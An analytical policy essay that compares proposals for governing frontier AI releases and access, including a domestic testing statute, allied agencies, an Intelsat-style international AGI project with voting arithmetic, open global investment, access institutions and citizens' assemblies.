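According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei proposed a law on 10 June 2026. It would have made the order his company received two days later much harder to issue. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release based on the results. Amodei gives one line to the danger that officials will play favourites, asking for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

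Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a framework released with the essay. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish their test results and a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would publish a review of that report. Anthropic suggests licences only for evaluators, so developers would not need one for each model.

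A government agency could act if reports are missing, if the evaluator is biased or unqualified, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the model is found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or, in extreme cases, limits on who may use a model already on sale.

Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue the developer instead of imposing a penalty itself. If a catastrophe looked imminent, it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. A developer could ask for a fast court review.

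Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to show a judge an evaluator's finding, not just a worrying report from Amazon, and explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous when less capable models could find the same flaws. If the danger had been real and urgent, officials could still have taken the model offline that Friday. But if an evaluator overlooks a serious flaw, an agency that can't use its own judgment may have to wait for somebody else to notice it.

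Anthropic presents these restraints as options that legislators can mix and match, so Congress could create the power to block without most of them. The right to challenge a decision belongs to the developer. A hospital that officials left off a list of trusted partners would have no appeal, because the framework covers whether a model is safe to release but barely covers who gets it early. To satisfy the domestic claim, a statute would also need published criteria for early access and an appeal for rejected applicants.

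Amodei also thinks anyone facing hostile government action, such as a lawsuit, should have AI at least as capable as whatever officials are using against them. This could help those applicants, and a clinic that can't afford good lawyers would benefit more than Anthropic would.

Outside evaluators would meet a small part of the plural claim, but companies may capture them. A developer could hire whichever evaluator asks the fewest questions, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to test. But they would work for the government the statute is supposed to restrain.

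The institute was criticising a rival plan from OpenAI, under which the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The developer would therefore make the final decision, whereas under Anthropic's plan a court could make it.

Congress might find even this difficult to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of AI laws, found that the strictest state bills had stalled by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. A power to block models would be among the strictest measures. Even a domestic statute that works well gives foreigners no vote, and a hospital in Nairobi could expect at most some warning from it.

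### Consulting the allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) tries to bring in other governments through four institutions. These include national regulators, which would review large training runs in advance and might eventually decide whether a developer may release the resulting model. They also include an International AI Agency, which would set common standards, inspect data centres and help to spread access, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power.

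A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some power to enforce its safeguards, because countries that rejected them could not import the best AI chips. The agreement would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and could get help with civilian nuclear technology. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool their money to train frontier models together.

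Belfield considers giving each ally a vote in this partnership, or requiring unanimity. He thinks the United States would probably refuse, because it could be outvoted or deadlocked. More likely, American officials would decide after informing and consulting the allies, and an unhappy ally could leave.

Allies can seriously threaten to leave the partnership before anyone has built the data centres. The Netherlands and Taiwan have the chip industry, and Britain and Canada have many of the researchers. Belfield thinks the allies could even threaten to start their own project, although those in East Asia depend on American military protection. But he also suggests putting the partnership's computing clusters in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. An ally that quit after paying for them would leave its investment behind.

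Belfield's preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid for a share of the work and got earlier access. But a paying partner may have little control over such a programme. In 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and ranking the allied project first for legitimacy seems generous if the allies have no vote.

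Being consulted is worth less when the other side can stop at any time. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. People in Britain feared that the US government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier models. A treaty could at least make testing by allies obligatory.

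Amodei's plan for allies has a similar gap. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and defences among its members and denies them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the US government could presumably still cut off access to an American model without consulting Japan.

A country outside the allied group would gain mainly through the agency. More than nine in ten UN members belong to the IAEA, and a similar body for AI could give Kenya a part in writing safety standards, but it could not make anyone sell Kenya a model. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. The chip agreement would also give a few wealthy countries a powerful way to punish everybody else.

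### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

Some governments once shared ownership of an important new technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, an organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites.

The United States was well ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built the network alone. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private system that served only rich countries. It signed the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. In the preamble, the governments recalled a UN principle that satellite communications should reach all nations "on a global and non-discriminatory basis".

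Each member put up capital, paid for the service it used, and received a return on its investment, along with free access to the inventions and technical data. Votes depended on how much of the system a country was expected to use. Officials first estimated this from international telephone traffic, but they also counted long American domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. New members could hold no more than 17 percent in total, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined.

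For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes, which in practice meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay a launch, but the United States could eventually go ahead with the support of those three. The members actually made most decisions unanimously.

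The American advantage did not last. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 percent of the votes, no matter how much it used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, lost that job by 1979. The other governments had at first accepted American control, partly because they could renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger.

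Poor countries benefited especially from a rule that Intelsat could not charge some customers more than others for the same service. When competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, poor ones paid less too. This is also partly why the arrangement ended. Rich countries had other suppliers by then, the Cold War was over, and in 2001 they let Intelsat become a private company.

### Who could outvote whom?

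Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat idea to AI. It proposes a single project to build AGI, with nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

The United States would have 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Companies could buy some, but only countries would vote.

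Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. The table assumes that countries have bought all the shares for sale and that every share carries a vote.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision under the draft treaty | Major decision if six founders must agree |
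|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The United States and countries in good standing | 62% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and the buyers | 75% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The United States can pass any ordinary decision by itself and block any decision. The others need more than a third of the votes to block a major decision on votes alone. The buyers and the countries in good standing have 33 percent together, so they fall just short. The eight smaller founders don't have enough votes either, but if major decisions also require six founders to agree, any four of the eight can block one.

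Now suppose companies buy all 23 percent. If shares that cannot vote don't count, 77 percent remains, and the American share becomes 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5 percent. That is more than two-thirds, so under the draft treaty the United States could make even major decisions alone. Companies would need to buy only 22 of the 23 percent to give it this power. The project would sell these shares in stages, so if unsold shares don't count either, the United States would have this power from the start.

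Kenya could be one of the countries in good standing. Half of their 10 percent of the votes is divided equally among them and half by population, which would give Kenya less than a tenth of one percent of all votes. Kenya might get no votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. It would still get a share of the profits and cheap, restricted access to models. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but doubts that anything broader is feasible.

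The draft treaty's list of major decisions also has a gap, because it includes when to deploy a model but does not mention withdrawing one. An order like the one against Fable 5 might therefore count as an ordinary decision, which the United States could take with its 52 percent.

The proposal includes technical measures to back up the votes. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down its data centres, and, if technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These measures would make it harder for Washington to take over the project, but they would also let a spy or hacker target nine governments instead of one. Similarly, a reader of an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many member states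 could hardly stop the technology from spreading.

The more serious objection is that the project would put the most powerful AI in one organisation. Hadshar and Davidson had the same worry about merging Western projects. Forethought shares it and supports the project only tentatively. A president would find it harder to seize the project if the other founders kept their votes and their switches, but if those protections failed, there would be no rival developer to turn to.

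### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Intelsat worked without the Soviet Union. An earlier American plan to share control of atomic energy needed Soviet agreement and never got it.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that make material for bombs. It would license safer uses and send inspectors everywhere. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and get rid of those it had. Baruch also wanted countries that cheated to face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

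Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered a few days later by proposing the opposite order, in which every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks, and the controls could come afterwards. He would not give up the veto.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anybody could check what the Soviets were building. The Soviet government also expected Western countries to outvote it in any new authority.

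Neither government did much to reassure the other. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the talks, and a month later adopted the law that cut off even Britain. At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch spoiled a real chance of agreement by insisting that no country could veto punishments for violations, or whether Stalin would have rejected any plan that let inspectors in.

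China would face a similar choice under the Forethought proposal. It could join, but not as a founder. It would also have to stop its own frontier training, while the United States kept more than half the votes in the only remaining project. Chinese leaders might well agree with Gromyko. Leaving China out would make an agreement quicker, as leaving out the Soviet Union did for Intelsat, but the United States and China would keep racing.

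### Buying a vote

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes giving foreigners a say by selling them shares, without a new treaty. One or more companies would build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could invest in them. A single foreign country might own as much as 20 percent of a company. The host government would promise not to seize the company or force foreign investors to sell.

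Under Bostrom's plan, the company would choose its products and customers, as AI companies mostly do now. The host government could block a sale to protect the public. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate the company's products at home and, if it was a public benefit corporation, sue it for neglecting its mission. Much of this already exists, so his plan is the easiest to start.

He also argues that it is fairer than nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to nearly 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's people. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

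The comparison usefully shows how many people a national project leaves out. But it treats all shares as equally influential, while Bostrom's own example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders owned 1 percent of the shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else owned one-vote shares, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by others, or about 91 percent of the total. Bostrom's numbers are only an illustration, and a company could choose much fairer ones. A nurse in Kenya with no savings would still have no vote unless a charity, a pension fund or her government bought shares on her behalf.

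Foreign shareholders would also have had little protection against the June order. Bostrom concedes that the host government may restrict sales to other countries, and perhaps to its own citizens. Investors could complain that such restrictions were costing them money, which might make officials more careful. But their votes would count mainly in choices the company still controls, such as Anthropic's first list of Mythos users.

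Readers of a later version of Bostrom's paper raised two other objections. One did not want to reward founders and early investors who, in his view, had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that the economy rarely ties rewards to that kind of risk, and that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily without confiscating them. Another reader pointed out that the people who run a company can use it for their own ends even when many others own shares. Bostrom answered that officials and charity executives do this too. He is right, but small shareholders cannot remove a founder who has 91 percent of the votes.

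### An institution to hand out access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and supply it to societies that would otherwise not have it. The paper also describes other bodies that would gather scientific evidence, set safety standards and carry out safety research.

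They compare the Collaborative to Gavi, which pools money from governments and donors to buy vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi's board has seats for countries that receive vaccines, countries that pay for them, manufacturers, researchers and campaign groups. A similar board for AI could give health ministers and hospital associations a formal part in distribution decisions, which would partly meet both the international and the plural claim. If the Collaborative could get the newest models, it would also be more useful to a clinic in Nairobi than the UN's proposed fund.

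During the Covid-19 pandemic, Gavi helped to run Covax, a programme for sharing vaccines worldwide. In spring 2021, India held back exports from Covax's biggest supplier, the Serum Institute, because infections at home were rising sharply. Deliveries to Covax did not resume until November. Covax had money, contracts and a board that represented many groups, but it could not get the vaccines out of India while the government was holding them back.

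An AI Collaborative that relied on American companies would be just as vulnerable to a letter from the Commerce Department cutting off its access. It would need a treaty in which supplier countries promised not to interrupt that access, or an open-weight model as a backup. Ho and colleagues also warn that many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use advanced AI, and that sharing it may spread dangerous abilities. The Collaborative would therefore have to turn down some applicants, and its officials could favour their friends as easily as officials in Washington could.

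### Citizens picked at random

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who hear from experts and then make recommendations. Members are chosen by lottery so that they roughly match the wider population. They don't need to win elections or raise money, so lobbyists have less to offer them.

Companies and governments have tried similar methods on AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans online to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A small model trained on the public's version was roughly as good at maths and language as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic still decided what to do with the results, and later added one of the principles, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial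 models.

The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most were willing to let chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry asked about 450 citizens what to do about online scams, including adverts with AI-made fakes of famous people, and a law against online fraud followed that summer.

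These trials suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and sometimes influence a law. None of them covered who should get a dangerous model, which is a harder question because some of the evidence may be secret. A jury in a spying case has the same problem, and courts manage it by vetting people and showing them summaries of the evidence.

An assembly also represents only the people entered in its lottery. If 150 members were drawn from the whole world in proportion to population, about six would be American and one would be Kenyan. A global assembly like this would come closer than any treaty to the all-affected principle, but it is hard to imagine the US government obeying it. A US assembly would be easier to set up and much easier for officials to accept, but it would give Kenyans no say.

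Whoever organises an assembly can also steer it by choosing the question and the experts. An assembly is far too slow to decide in an emergency whether to switch off a model. It would be better at writing the criteria for a list of trusted partners, for instance how to weigh a rural hospital against a large bank.

### Comparing the proposals

The ratings below are rough judgments, and a good version of any arrangement could easily do better than a bad version of another.

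| Proposal | Check on the home government | Voice for foreigners | Voice for non-state parties | Speed in an emergency | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic statute | Strong, if a court must uphold restrictions | None | Some, through outside evaluators | Fast, with temporary orders | Moderate |
| Allied partnership, agency and chip agreement | Weak, since Washington only consults | Some for allies, little for others | Some, for partner companies | Fast, if Washington decides | Low to moderate |
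| Intelsat-style project | Moderate on major decisions, weak on others | Real for founders, tiny for most countries | Almost none, since companies cannot vote | Fast for ordinary decisions, slow for major ones | Low |
| Open global investment | Weak, since the host can still block sales | Some, for those who can buy shares | Strong for investors | Fast | High |
| Access institution | Weak without a treaty | Strong, if recipients sit on the board | Strong | Slow | Moderate |
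| Citizens' assembly | Weak unless a law gives it force | Depends on who is in the lottery | Strong | Very slow | High as advice, low with binding power |

The arrangements easiest to set up would leave the home government's power over foreigners mostly unchanged, because that government would have to agree to them. It might accept tighter limits if other countries had something to trade, as Europe did when the Intelsat agreement came up for renewal.

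A statute could combine several of these by letting officials act alone at first and requiring more people to agree the longer a restriction lasts. For example, the Commerce Department could cut off a model at once, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a court upheld it and most allied testing agencies agreed. Under that rule, the June order would have expired on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 came back, unless officials had persuaded people outside the administration that the danger was real. The statute would also have to stop officials from reissuing the order on the same evidence. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it needs broad agreement beforehand.
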